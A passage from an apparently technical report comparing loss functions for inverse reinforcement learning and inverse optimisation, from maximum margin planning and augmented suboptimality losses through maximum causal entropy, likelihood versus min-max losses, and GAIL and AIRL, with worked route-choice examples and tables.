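For each policy, the expression inside the maximum is a straight-line function of w. The maximum of straight-line functions is convex, so J is convex too. But J has corners where two policies tie for the maximum and the slope is undefined. At a corner, the slope is replaced by a subgradient, which is any vector g for which the line with slope g through the current point never rises above J.

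To find one, let πᵢ* be a policy that attains the maximum at the current weights w, and write ℓᵢ for the hinge loss on demonstration i. At any other weights v the maximum is at least as large as the value πᵢ* gives there, so

ℓᵢ(v) ≥ v·μᵢ(πᵢ*) + Dᵢ(πᵢ*) − v·μᵢᴱ = ℓᵢ(w) + (v − w)·(μᵢ(πᵢ*) − μᵢᴱ).

The subgradient of ℓᵢ is therefore μᵢ(πᵢ*) − μᵢᴱ, the difference between the feature expectations of the strongest rival and those of the expert. With step size η, the update is

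w ← w − η [ λw + (1/n) Σᵢ (μᵢ(πᵢ*) − μᵢᴱ) ].

It raises the weight of any feature the expert collects more of than the rival, and lowers the weight of any feature the rival collects more of.

Finding πᵢ* is a planning problem. If Dᵢ is a sum over steps, the analyst can add each step's share to the reward for that step, as a bonus for departing from the demonstration, and run an ordinary planner. Ratliff, Bagnell and colleagues, in *Maximum Margin Planning (MMP)*, list A*, Dijkstra's algorithm and solvers for Markov decision processes as suitable. The subgradient method needs only one plan per demonstration at each iteration. Giving a quadratic programming solver the full list of constraints is impractical, because even 100 states with 4 actions each allow about 10⁶⁰ deterministic policies.

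For the three routes, suppose the updates start from w = (0, 0), with a margin of 1 over both B and C, a step size of 0.5 and no penalty on the length of w. B and C both score 1 with their bonuses, while A scores 0. If the planner returns B, the subgradient is (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1), and the weights move to (0.5, −0.5). Now C scores 1 with its bonus and A scores 0.5, so the planner returns C and the weights move to (1, −0.5). At these weights, A scores 1, and with their bonuses C scores 1 and B scores 0.5, so the loss is zero and the updates stop. A small penalty on the length of w would then shrink the second weight to zero, since the margin over B is larger than necessary.

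Slack keeps the problem solvable when the expert errs, but according to lecture slides from the University of Toronto, the method still performs worse when the expert is suboptimal. If the expert's choices vary, minimising a hinge loss can rank the wrong option first.

### How the choice of margin changes the reward

In the three-route example, the expert's choice of A requires only that w₁ ≥ 0, which makes A at least as good as C, and that w₁ ≥ w₂, which makes A at least as good as B. Many weight vectors satisfy both conditions, and the margins determine which one is recovered. The table gives the shortest weight vector for each of four choices of margin, calculated for this report. In the last row, each margin equals the distance between the two routes' features, which is √2 for A and B and 1 for A and C.

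| Margin over B | Margin over C | Shortest weights | Best route if A closes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | (1, 0) | B and C tie |
| 2 | 1 | (1, −1) | C |
| 1 | 2 | (2, 0) | B and C tie |
| √2 ≈ 1.41 | 1 | (1, −0.41) | C |

In the first row, the expert already beats both alternatives by exactly 1 under the weights (1, 0), so a non-zero weight on the tunnel would only make the weight vector longer. If the margin over B rises to 2, the weights must satisfy w₁ − w₂ ≥ 2, and the shortest vector that does so is (1, −1). The tunnel now carries a penalty as large as the main road's reward, although the expert's behaviour hasn't changed. Raising the margin over C to 2 instead doubles the main road's weight and leaves the tunnel's at zero.

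None of these weights rewards the tunnel. But an expert with true weights (1, 0.5) would also take A every time, and would prefer B if A closed. The expert's choices fit a pleasant, neutral or unpleasant tunnel equally well. The analyst's margins determine both the scale of the recovered reward and whether it penalises the tunnel.

All four rewards reproduce the choice of A, so the margins matter mainly if the reward will be used after a road closure. An analyst can find out which conclusions depend on the margins by refitting with different ones.

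### Margins for single actions

A planner in the training loop can be expensive. *Maximum Margin Planning* also assumes linear features, although Bagnell, Chestnutt and colleagues (2006), in *Boosting Structured Prediction for Imitation Learning*, extended it with boosting, which builds a function by adding up many simple ones. Piot, Geist and Pietquin (2014), in *Boosted and Reward-regularized Classification for Apprenticeship Learning*, also use boosting, but they remove the planner by applying the margin to single actions. Their algorithm, RCAL, gives every action a in state s a score q(s, a) and minimises the average over the demonstrated states of

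maxₐ [q(s, a) + D(s, a)] − q(s, a_E),

where a_E is the expert's action and D is again zero for the expert's choice. On its own this is ordinary large-margin classification, which ignores where actions lead. Adding a constant to the scores of all the actions in one state leaves the loss unchanged.

RCAL brings in the dynamics by treating q as the expert's long-run values. Each recorded move from s to s′ then implies a reward,

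R̂ = q(s, a) − γ maxₐ′ q(s′, a′),

and RCAL adds λ times the average of |R̂| to the classification loss. The penalty favours scores that imply a zero reward on most moves. Adding a constant c(s) to every score in state s changes R̂ by c(s) − γc(s′), which is potential shaping with potential −c. So where the classification loss is indifferent between shaped versions of a reward, the penalty picks a sparse one. The recorded moves may include some that the expert did not make, and they provide the only information about the dynamics that RCAL needs.

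This convenience has two drawbacks. The penalty is not convex in q, so the algorithm may stop at a local minimum. It also takes the absolute value of each move's implied reward before averaging, so it penalises randomness in an action's outcome. For illustration, suppose an action has a score of 1.8 and leads with equal probability to a state worth 4 or one worth 0, with γ = 0.9. Its average implied reward is 1.8 − 0.9 × 2 = 0, but the two moves imply rewards of −1.8 and 1.8, so the penalty treats the action as if its reward had size 1.8. Piot and colleagues prove that with enough data the penalty is never smaller than the intended one, so a low penalty still means a sparse reward.

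### The same losses in inverse optimisation

Operations researchers study a closely related problem called inverse optimisation. An expert receives a signal s, such as a list of customers, and picks an option x from a feasible set, such as the routes that visit them all. The analyst knows the feasible set but not the cost the expert minimises. Dong (2026), in *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, classes Ng and Russell's method as inverse optimisation, with the reward weights as the unknowns and the expert's optimality as the constraint. A cost is a negative reward, so the formulas below still use the reward weights w. φ(x) denotes the features of option x, with the signal omitted from the notation.

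Mohajerin Esfahani, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Data-driven Inverse Optimization with Imperfect Information*, begin with what they call the identifiability loss, the squared difference between the true objective and the candidate at the observed option. An analyst would ideally minimise this loss but cannot compute it from choices, because the analyst never sees how much the expert values an option.

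The predictability loss uses only observable quantities. It is the distance from the expert's option x to the nearest option that is optimal under w:

ℓ_pred(w) = min D(x, y) over the options y that are optimal under w

Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues use squared Euclidean distance for D. If D is instead 1 for every option other than x, the loss is the wrong-choice error on a single observation, except that ties count as correct. Like the wrong-choice error, the loss is hard to minimise.

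Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues therefore proposed the suboptimality loss, which measures the shortfall in value instead of the distance between options:

ℓ_sub(w) = max over y of w·φ(y) − w·φ(x)

They compare this substitution to replacing the 0–1 loss with the hinge loss. The suboptimality loss is convex in w, and it is the limit of a likelihood loss multiplied by the expert's temperature as that temperature goes to zero. They also define a bounded rationality loss for an expert who accepts anything within δ of the best, which penalizes only shortfalls greater than δ.

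*Learning in Inverse Optimization* (Zattoni Scroccaro, Atasoy and Mohajerin Esfahani, 2023) points out that the suboptimality loss is regret with the two sets of weights exchanged. It measures how bad the expert's choice is under the candidate weights, so the analyst can compute it without knowing the true ones. The two can differ greatly. In the three-route example, let the true weights be (1, 0) and the candidate weights (0.1, 0.2). Route B is best under the candidate weights, so the regret is 1, but the suboptimality loss is only 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. Dividing the candidate weights by 10 reduces the loss to 0.01 and leaves the regret at 1.

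If the weights keep shrinking, they approach w = 0, where the suboptimality loss is zero. An analyst has to rule out that solution by fixing the size of the weights, but weights of a fixed size do not form a convex set. In one experiment, Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues set the largest absolute weight to 1 and solve two linear programmes for each weight, with that weight fixed at 1 in one and −1 in the other.

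A small suboptimality loss guarantees accurate predictions only in some problems. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues prove that the suboptimality loss is at least c/2 times the predictability loss, where c measures the curvature of the candidate cost as a function of the option. If the cost is linear in the option, as when a route's cost is the sum of its road segments' costs, c is zero and the bound reduces to the fact that the suboptimality loss is not negative.

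### Augmented suboptimality loss

Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues fix both problems by adding the distance inside the maximum. Their augmented suboptimality loss is

ℓ_aug(w) = max over y of [w·φ(y) − w·φ(x) + D(x, y)].

This is the hinge loss of maximum margin planning in different notation. According to Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues, the two methods coincide when the features are linear in the option, the penalty on the weights is their Euclidean length, and D is the Hamming distance, which counts the positions where two lists of zeros and ones differ.

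The augmented loss is an upper bound on the predictability loss. To prove this, let y* be any option that is optimal under w.

1. The predictability loss is the distance to the nearest optimal option, so ℓ_pred(w) ≤ D(x, y*).
2. Since y* is optimal, w·φ(y*) − w·φ(x) is zero or more. Adding it can only increase the right-hand side, so ℓ_pred(w) ≤ D(x, y*) + w·φ(y*) − w·φ(x).
3. The right-hand side is the value of the bracket in ℓ_aug at y = y*. The maximum over all options is at least as large, so ℓ_pred(w) ≤ ℓ_aug(w).

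The proof requires no assumption about the curvature of the cost function, but it does require the expert's option to belong to the feasible set. This condition can fail in practice. For example, a delivery driver may go back to a customer with a missing parcel when the analyst's set allows only one visit per customer. The augmented loss can then be negative, and Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues suggest replacing negative values with zero, which in effect ignores those observations.

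The table, worked here, compares the three losses when the expert takes A and the distance to either of the other routes is 1.

| Weights | Best route | Predictability | Suboptimality | Augmented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | all tie | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (0.1, 0.2) | B | 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| (0.1, 0) | A | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| (1, 0.5) | A | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | A | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The zero reward no longer has zero loss, because every alternative still has its distance added to its score. Like any hinge loss, the augmented loss also penalises rewards that predict the expert perfectly but by too small a margin, such as (1, 0.5). Doubling those weights would reduce the loss to zero, but no rescaling helps if two options tie under the true reward.

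An augmented loss of zero therefore implies that the expert's option is optimal, but the converse can fail. It holds if, for each option, some allowed weights make that option beat every other by at least the distance between the two. Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues call this a strong assumption that does not hold in general, although without it the loss still performed well in their experiments.

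### The incenter and the circumcenter

If any non-zero weights make every observed choice optimal, all such weights form a cone, because multiplying them by a positive number leaves the choices optimal. On each face of the cone, an expert's choice ties with one of its alternatives. In the three-route example, the cone contains every direction from straight down, where A ties with C, to 45 degrees above horizontal, where A ties with B.

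Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues propose the incenter, the direction inside the cone that makes the largest angle with the nearest face. For weights of length 1, the sine of the angle to the face for alternative y is w·(φ(x) − φ(y)) divided by the distance ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖. The incenter maximises the smallest of these ratios, which we can call r. Dividing the weights by r turns the problem into a familiar one:

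minimise ‖w‖ subject to w·(φ(x) − φ(y)) ≥ ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ for every observation and every alternative y

So the incenter is the shortest weight vector that meets every margin when each margin equals the distance between the features of the observed choice and those of the alternative. For the three routes, the incenter points along (1, −0.41), 22.5 degrees below horizontal and 67.5 degrees from each edge of the cone. The convex form requires the cone to have an interior, meaning some weights make every observed choice strictly better than its alternatives.

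Besbes and colleagues (2023) proposed the circumcenter, the direction that minimises the largest angle to any direction in the cone. They proved that it gives the best worst-case regret when an adversary can pick the true weights from anywhere in the cone. The incenter protects against errors in the data, because it is the direction that stays inside the cone under the largest shift of any face. Computing the incenter is a convex problem when the options are few enough to list, but computing the circumcenter is intractable in general.

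With only two features, the two centres coincide because both bisect the cone, but with three they can differ. One example, worked out for this report, is a narrow cone whose flat slice is a triangle with sides of 5, 5 and 8. The smallest circle that contains the triangle has its centre at the midpoint of the long side, so the circumcenter lies on a face of the cone, and its weights make one of the expert's choices only tie with an alternative. The largest circle that fits inside the triangle has its centre about 1.33 from every side.

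The incenter's margin depends on the units of the features, so it is not a neutral choice. If the analyst records the tunnel in units a tenth as large, B's features become (0, 10) and the shortest weights change from (1, −0.41) to about (1, −0.90). Route B's score then falls from −0.41 to about −9.05, while A's stays at 1 (worked here), even though the routes and the expert's behaviour have not changed.

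### Tests on simulated experts

Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues tested these choices on simulated experts whose true weights they knew. In the first experiment, each expert made six yes-or-no decisions, such as which products to buy, subject to four random constraints. The researchers drew ten random sets of true cost weights between 0 and 1 and generated 100 training and 100 test problems for each set. They rescaled the true and recovered weights to a common length and measured the distance between them as the number of training examples grew.

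The second experiment had ten decisions and eight constraints, and the true cost weights lay between −1 and 1. The researchers added noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to the weights before each training choice, so in most cases no single set of weights could explain all the data. The test choices had no noise.

The table shows how long each method took and which methods came closest to the true weights. The ellipsoidal versions fit an elliptical cone instead of a circular one, and the cutting-plane methods add constraints step by step.

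| Method | Noiseless choices | Noisy choices |
|---|---|---|
| Any consistent weights | 69 s | not applicable |
| Incenter; augmented loss for noisy choices | **98 s** | **241 s** |
| Ellipsoidal version of the above | **915 s** | **351 s** |
| Circumcenter | 1,323 s | not applicable |
| Ellipsoidal circumcenter | **1,345 s** | not applicable |
| Suboptimality loss | not tested | 230 s |
| Cutting plane | 206 s | 440 s |
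| Predictability loss | 236 s | 6,192 s |

The methods in bold had the lowest error in the recovered weights and performed about equally well. They also gave the most accurate decisions on the test problems and the smallest excess costs. With noisy choices, the augmented loss took only 5 per cent longer than the plain suboptimality loss and recovered the weights more accurately.

Minimising the predictability loss gave worse predictions on new problems than minimising an upper bound on it. In the noiseless experiment, this is because every set of weights in the cone has a predictability loss of zero on the training data, so minimising the loss does not favour the middle of the cone over its boundary. Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues similarly suggest that the three best methods did well because they choose weights away from the boundary.

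The design of the experiments favors such methods. If the true weights are spread evenly over a box, a central guess is sensible, but the weights of an expert who cares about only one or two features may lie near the edge of the cone. The analyst also had exactly the right features, and the noise was small compared with most of the weights. The results are good evidence that adding a margin improves on the plain suboptimality loss in problems like these, but weaker evidence about experts who make large errors or have motives the features don't capture.

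A third experiment tested which of the expert's choices the margin should cover. Each expert chose six continuous quantities and made six yes-or-no decisions. The augmented loss again recovered the true weights best. Including the continuous quantities in the distance D improved the results slightly, mostly when there were very few examples, but raised the computing time from 694 to 7,060 seconds.

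On real data the same choice made a much larger difference. The researchers took records of 198 breast cancer patients, 47 of whom had a recurrence, and treated each outcome as the decision of a doctor predicting whether the disease will return and after how many months. For patients without a recurrence, the number of months was how long they were known to have been disease-free. The table shows errors averaged over 20 random splits of the data, each holding out 10 per cent of the patients.

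| Method | Error in months | Wrong on recurrence |
|---|---|---|
| Augmented loss, margin for recurrence only | 51.17 | 20% |
| Augmented loss, margin for recurrence and months | 27.33 | 21% |
| Separate regression and classification | 27.44 | 21.25% |

Without a margin for the months, the correct number only had to score at least as well as one that was off by years, and the average error nearly doubled. With the margin, the method did about as well as the best of the standard regression and classification methods the researchers tried. The records contain no true reward to compare with the recovered one, so these errors measure only prediction.

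## Likelihood losses and the expert as a noisy chooser

Margin methods use slack to allow for an expert's mistakes, but they don't model how often the expert makes them. A likelihood loss is based on such a model, which assigns a probability to every choice the expert could make under each candidate reward. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the recorded choices, so minimising it selects the reward that makes those choices most probable.

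Take a softmax expert with temperature τ who picks once from a list of options. The negative log-probability of picking option x, multiplied by τ to put it in units of reward, is

ℓ_lik(w) = τ log Σ exp(w·φ(y)/τ) − w·φ(x), where the sum runs over all options y.

The first term is a soft maximum, which lies a little above the highest score and moves closer to it as τ falls. The loss is therefore the expert's shortfall from the soft maximum, whereas the suboptimality loss is the shortfall from the ordinary maximum. Sequences of choices are harder to model because the value of an action depends on what the expert will do later.

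### Matching features with the most random policy

Abbeel and Ng's guarantee requires only that the learner match the expert's feature expectations, and many policies can do so. Ziebart and colleagues (2008) proposed choosing the most random (maximum entropy) of them. Gleave and Toyer mention a game-theoretic justification, which is that the maximum entropy distribution minimises the expected log loss if an adversary can choose the true distribution from all those that fit the data.

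The features may now depend on the action as well as the state. The causal entropy of a policy is the expected discounted sum of its randomness at each step, H(π) = E[−Σ γᵗ log π(aₜ|sₜ)], and the problem is to

maximise H(π) subject to μ(π) = μ(π_E).

The standard way to handle such a constraint is to charge for breaking it, at a price w for each feature. This turns the objective into H(π) + w·(μ(π) − μ(π_E)). For fixed prices, the last term is a constant, so the best policy maximises its return w·μ(π) plus its entropy. The prices thus act as reward weights, although the problem began without a reward. Setting the derivative with respect to each action probability to zero gives

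π_w(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)), with Q(s, a) = w·φ(s, a) + γE[V(S′)] and V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a),

where the sum runs over actions. This is the maximum causal entropy expert with temperature 1. In a task with a fixed number of steps, the analyst can compute Q and V by working backwards from the last step. The procedure is ordinary value iteration with a soft maximum in place of the maximum.

The remaining task is to find the right prices. With a general temperature τ, they minimise

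L(w) = max over π of [w·μ(π) + τH(π)] − w·μ(π_E),

which is the soft optimal value minus the expert's return. A small change in w also changes the best policy, but at a maximum this has no first-order effect on the value. Only the direct effect of w remains, so the gradient is

∇L(w) = μ(π_w) − μ(π_E),

the learner's feature expectations minus the expert's. Maximum margin planning has a similar update, but it compares the expert with a single strongest rival, whereas π_w spreads its probability over every action. At the minimum the gradient is zero and the features match, as the original problem required.

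In this example, a driver chooses between the main road A, the tunnel B and route C, which have features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0). The driver takes them on 70, 10 and 20 per cent of trips, respectively. At w = (0, 0) and τ = 1, the learner picks each route a third of the time, so its feature expectations are (0.33, 0.33), while the driver's are (0.70, 0.10). One gradient step of size 1 moves the weights to (0.37, −0.23) and lowers the loss from 1.10 to 0.94. The loss reaches its minimum of 0.80 at w = (log(0.7/0.2), log(0.1/0.2)) ≈ (1.25, −0.69), where the learner takes each route as often as the driver does. The learner can infer from the occasional trips on B and C that the driver dislikes the tunnel, but it could not infer this if the driver always took A.

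Gleave and Toyer note that the problem of choosing a policy is not convex in the action probabilities, so it isn't obvious that minimising L solves it. Zeng, Garcia and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, prove that it does for linear rewards in discounted infinite-horizon tasks. They start from the likelihood, written as a two-level problem. The lower level finds the entropy-maximising policy for a given reward, and the upper level adjusts the reward to make the expert's actions as probable as possible under that policy.

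The likelihood version also works for a neural network reward. The gradient has the same form, with the derivative of the reward with respect to its parameters replacing the features. The loss is no longer convex in the parameters and the feature-matching argument no longer applies, but Gleave and Toyer say the method still appears to work well in practice.

### Random transitions and the causal form

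The 2008 version, maximum entropy IRL, assigns probabilities to whole paths rather than single actions. At temperature 1, the probability of a path is proportional to exp(return). If the starting state is fixed and every action has a deterministic outcome, this gives the same path probabilities as the causal version, because the values V cancel along the path and leave only its rewards and a constant.

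When outcomes are random, multiplying exp(return) by the transition probabilities gives the wrong model of the expert. The entropy of a path includes the randomness of the environment as well as that of the expert's actions, so maximising the total favours actions with uncertain outcomes. Gleave and Toyer explain the error by moving the transition probabilities into the exponent, where a transition with probability ½ subtracts log 2 ≈ 0.69 from the return. Under this model, the expert can in effect choose a lucky outcome by giving up 0.69 units of reward, which no real policy can do.

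The mistake can reverse the recommended action. In an example constructed for this report, a driver chooses between a safe road, which has a reward of 1, and a short cut that is blocked half the time. The short cut has a reward of 3 when it is clear, and the analyst wants to infer the reward x for getting stuck. In 100 trips, the driver takes the safe road 90 times and the short cut 10 times, and gets stuck on 5 of those 10 short-cut trips.

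The path model assigns weights of e¹, ½e³ and ½eˣ to the three outcomes. The best fit predicts that 5 per cent of trips are blocked, which requires x ≈ 0.30. The short cut then has an average reward of 1.65, so the analyst concludes that the driver should always take it. In the causal model, the driver compares the actions before knowing the outcome. A driver who takes the short cut one time in ten must value it at log 9 ≈ 2.20 less than the safe road, so its average reward is −1.20 and x ≈ −5.39.

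The fitted path model also predicts that the driver will find the short cut clear on 75 per cent of trips and get stuck on 5 per cent, although the two outcomes are equally likely whenever the driver takes it. Maximum causal entropy IRL, which Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2010, avoids this by counting only the randomness of the expert's actions, given what the expert knows when choosing.

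### Maximum likelihood and the min-max loss

L(w) is also called the min-max loss, because the analyst minimises over rewards a quantity that already contains a maximum over policies. Many accounts treat minimising it as equivalent to maximising the likelihood. For tasks with T steps and no discounting, *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) shows when this is true.

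The argument compares the two losses on a single demonstration. Let J* be the soft optimal value averaged over starting states, and let Vₜ be the soft value when the steps from t onwards remain.

1. By the softmax formula, the loss on step t is −τ log π(aₜ|sₜ) = Vₜ(sₜ) − rₜ − E[Vₜ₊₁(S′)], where the average is over the states that could have followed.
2. The state that did follow may be better or worse than average. Write δₜ = Vₜ₊₁(sₜ₊₁) − E[Vₜ₊₁(S′)] for this luck. The loss on step t becomes Vₜ(sₜ) − Vₜ₊₁(sₜ₊₁) − rₜ + δₜ.
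3. Summed over all steps, the values cancel except for V₁(s₁), which equals J* plus the luck δ₀ of the starting state.

The result is

−τ Σ log π(aₜ|sₜ) = [J* − Σ rₜ] + Σ δₜ.

The left side is the likelihood loss times τ, and the bracket is the min-max loss. Luck averages to zero even if the expert isn't a softmax chooser, so with unlimited data the two losses agree. If the starting state is fixed and all transitions are deterministic, every δₜ is zero and the losses agree on any sample. Otherwise they differ on a finite sample by an amount that depends on the candidate reward.

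A small example worked out for this report shows how the two losses can disagree. A driver chooses between a car park with reward 0 and a street where a space is free half the time. Finding a space has an unknown reward w, and finding none has reward 0. In 20 trips, the driver picks the street 10 times and finds a space 7 times. The likelihood depends only on the choices, which are evenly split, so it gives w = 0. The min-max loss matches the number of spaces found. A learner would have to pick the street 70 per cent of the time to expect 7 spaces in 20 trips, which gives w ≈ 1.69. This apparent preference for the street comes from the driver's luck in finding 7 spaces when the expected number was 5.

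The usual update, the learner's feature expectations minus the expert's, minimises the min-max loss. To derive this update from the likelihood, Gleave and Toyer replace the average over possible next states with the next states in the demonstrations. They consider this a reasonable approximation if the dataset is large enough.

The min-max loss has the advantage of always being convex in the reward, because it is a maximum of linear functions of the reward. The likelihood loss adds the luck terms, each a difference of two convex functions, so it need not be convex. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give a two-step example. From state x, one action leads to state y and the other leads to x or y with equal probability. There is no reward on the first step. On the second, one action earns θₓ in state x or θᵧ in state y, and the other earns nothing. In the only demonstration, the expert takes the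 uncertain action, reaches y and takes the rewarded action there. The likelihood column in the table gives their values, and the other two columns are this report's calculations. All values are at temperature 1.

| Candidate (θₓ, θᵧ) | Min-max loss | Luck | Likelihood loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 4) | 0.35 | 0.95 | 1.29 |
| (−1, 3), halfway between | 0.28 | 1.37 | 1.64 |
| (−4, 2) | 0.43 | 1.05 | 1.48 |

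The likelihood loss is higher at the midpoint than at either end, so it is not convex. An algorithm that only moves downhill is therefore not guaranteed to reach the lowest value. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour say it is unclear whether the likelihood version is computationally tractable when transitions are random.

They also show that, with unlimited data, each loss is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the expert's distribution over paths to the model's, apart from a constant that depends only on the expert. This divergence is the average, over the expert's paths, of the logarithm of the ratio of each path's probability under the expert to its probability under the model. If no candidate reward reproduces the expert's behaviour, minimising either loss selects the one that comes closest by this measure.

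Behavioural cloning fits a policy directly to the demonstrations by maximum likelihood and infers no reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that this is equivalent to minimising the min-max loss over rewards of the form τ log p(a|s), where p ranges over the allowed policies. This equivalence holds on any sample because every state has a soft value of zero under such a reward, so chance in the sampled transitions cannot make the two losses differ. Compared with cloning, inverse reinforcement learning therefore adds a restriction on the reward, for example that it be linear in a few features.

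### One family of losses

Likelihood and suboptimality losses belong to a family called Fenchel–Young losses, which Blondel and colleagues described in 2020. Sakaue, Bao and Tsuchiya (2025), in *Revisiting Online Learning Approach to Inverse Linear Optimization*, bring the family into inverse optimisation. Each member has a regulariser Ω, a function that makes some policies more costly than others. In the notation used so far, the loss is

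L_Ω(w) = max over π of [w·μ(π) − Ω(π)] + Ω(π_E) − w·μ(π_E).

For a single choice, π is a probability distribution over the options, and π_E puts all its probability on the option chosen. The loss is never negative, because the expert's own policy is one of the candidates in the maximum. The loss is also convex in w, and the maximising policy's feature expectations minus the expert's feature expectations are always a subgradient, which is why the updates for such different methods look alike.

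Sakaue and colleagues prove that the suboptimality loss is the member of the family with no regulariser, and they list the squared and logistic losses as other members. The table shows two other cases for a single observed choice x.

| Regulariser Ω | Policy that attains the maximum | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| none | the best option | suboptimality loss |
| −τ × entropy | softmax | τ × likelihood loss |
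| −average distance from x | the strongest rival | augmented suboptimality loss |

The last regulariser differs from the others in that it changes with each observation.

Lowering the temperature turns the likelihood loss into the suboptimality loss. The entropy of a lottery over K options lies between 0 and log K, so adding τ times the entropy raises the maximum by at most τ log K. Hence

ℓ_sub(w) ≤ ℓ_lik(w) ≤ ℓ_sub(w) + τ log K,

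and the gap closes as τ goes to zero. For a task with T steps and K actions, the gap is at most τT log K without discounting. In the three-route example, suppose the driver takes A and the candidate weights are (0.1, 0.2), which give a suboptimality loss of 0.1. The likelihood loss, in units of reward, is 1.10 at τ = 1, 0.141 at τ = 0.1 and 0.100 at τ = 0.01.

The zero reward has a suboptimality loss of zero, the lowest possible, but a likelihood loss of τ log K, because a driver with no preferences would pick each of the K options equally often. At a positive temperature, the zero reward is the best fit only if the expert's average features match those of random choice. The analyst can therefore exclude it without adding a margin or fixing the length of the weights, though this protection disappears as the temperature approaches zero.

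### Temperature and the scale of the reward

Behaviour alone doesn't determine the reward's scale, because a softmax expert's choices depend only on w/τ. The analyst sets the scale by choosing a temperature, usually τ = 1. With τ = 1, an option worth 1 unit of reward more than another is e ≈ 2.72 times as likely to be chosen.

The size of the weights at a fixed temperature therefore measures how consistently a person chooses. If two drivers have the same priorities but one is less attentive, an analyst who assumes τ = 1 for both will infer smaller weights for the less attentive driver, who may care just as much about avoiding the tunnel. For the same reason, adding up the inferred rewards of several people gives the most influence to the most consistent choosers.

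The temperature also matters when someone uses the reward to train a new policy. Gleave and Toyer point out that multiplying a reward by more than 1 makes the soft optimal policy less random. Suppose an engineer takes the weights (1.25, −0.69), inferred at τ = 1 from the driver who takes A on 70 per cent of trips, and trains a softmax policy with τ = 0.5. Halving the temperature squares the odds between any two routes, so the new policy takes A on 91 per cent of trips. The engineer must keep τ = 1 to imitate the driver, but can ignore the temperature if the goal is only to find the best route.

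### When the expert never varies

If the driver always takes A, no finite weights minimise the likelihood loss. A softmax policy gives B and C some probability, so it cannot match the driver's features exactly. With weights (1, 0) and τ = 1, the loss is 0.55. Multiplying the weights by 10 reduces it to about 0.0001, and larger multiples bring it ever closer to zero. The same happens whenever some weights make every observed choice strictly better than its alternatives.

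The analyst can stop the growth by limiting the length of the weights to some number B. The loss then has a minimum, and a short argument shows which way the weights point as B grows. For a direction u of length 1, let m(u) be the smallest score by which the chosen option beats any of its K alternatives. The loss at the weights Bu lies between

log(1 + exp(−B·m(u))) and log(1 + K exp(−B·m(u))).

If a direction u has a larger m than a direction v, the upper bound for u falls below the lower bound for v once B exceeds log K / (m(u) − m(v)). So as B increases, the minimiser turns towards the direction in which m is largest. More demonstrations change the constants but not this limiting behaviour. The argument also applies to whole paths when transitions are deterministic.

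The limiting direction is the one a hinge method finds by minimising the length of the weight vector subject to a margin of 1 over every alternative. In the three-route example, that direction is (1, 0). The table gives the minimisers, calculated for this report.

| Limit on length | Weights | Angle from (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.93, −0.38) | 22° |
| 10 | (9.87, −1.62) | 9° |
| 100 | (99.94, −3.36) | 2° |

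With a limit of 1, the tunnel's penalty is 41 per cent of the main road's reward, and with a limit of 100 it is 3 per cent, although the data are the same in every row. When an analyst assumes a noisy expert but observes a perfectly consistent one, the analyst's own settings determine how bad the tunnel appears to be, as they do in a margin method. This argument applies to the exact minimiser under a limit on length. An algorithm that stops early may reach a solution that points in a different direction.

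### Adversarial losses

Each step of the likelihood gradient needs the soft optimal policy for the current reward, which is expensive to compute in large environments. Adversarial methods train a policy alongside a classifier instead. In generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016, the classifier, or discriminator, receives a state and an action and estimates the probability D(s, a) that they came from the expert and not from the learner. Its loss is the cross-entropy,

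−E_expert[log D(s, a)] − E_learner[log(1 − D(s, a))].

The learner is rewarded for actions that the discriminator attributes to the expert, and the two take turns to improve.

For a fixed learner, the best discriminator is D = p_E/(p_E + p_π), where p_E and p_π are the frequencies of the pair (s, a) under the expert and the learner. Its loss is log 4 − 2·JSD, where JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of the two distributions from their midpoint. This loss therefore measures how far the learner's behaviour is from the expert's, and is highest, at log 4 ≈ 1.39, when the two are identical. The discriminator then outputs ½ everywhere, whatever reward the expert was pursuing.

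The table, calculated for this report, shows this for the driver with shares of 70, 10 and 20 per cent. The implied reward is log D − log(1 − D), which equals log(p_E/p_π).

| Route | D, learner picks evenly | Implied reward | D, learner matches driver | Implied reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B | 0.23 | −1.20 | 0.5 | 0 |
| C | 0.38 | −0.51 | 0.5 | 0 |

At the start, the implied reward ranks the routes correctly, but only because the learner happened to choose evenly between them. Had it started by taking A on 90 per cent of trips, A would have had a negative reward, since the driver takes it less often than that. The discriminator's output indicates only how the learner's choices must change to match the driver's, and once they match, the implied reward is zero for every route. Zeng and colleagues report the related objection that a discriminator depends so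 heavily on the learner's policy and the environment that its reward is usually of no use for a new task.

A constant discriminator can still affect behaviour if episodes vary in length. Some implementations use −log(1 − D) as the learner's reward, which is never negative and equals 0.69 per step when D = ½, so the learner gains by prolonging the episode. Others use log D, which is never positive and equals −0.69 per step when D = ½, so the learner gains by ending the episode. Gleave and Toyer cite Kostrikov and colleagues (2019), who observed that a fixed positive reward per step is enough to produce seemingly competent hopping in Hopper, a simulated robot whose episode ends when it falls. Good performance on such a task is weak evidence that the method has learned a reward. Gleave and Toyer recommend comparing algorithms in environments where every episode has the same length.

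Adversarial IRL (AIRL), which Fu, Luo and Levine published in 2018, keeps the reward by building the learner's known policy into the discriminator:

D(s, a) = exp f(s, a) / (exp f(s, a) + π(a|s)).

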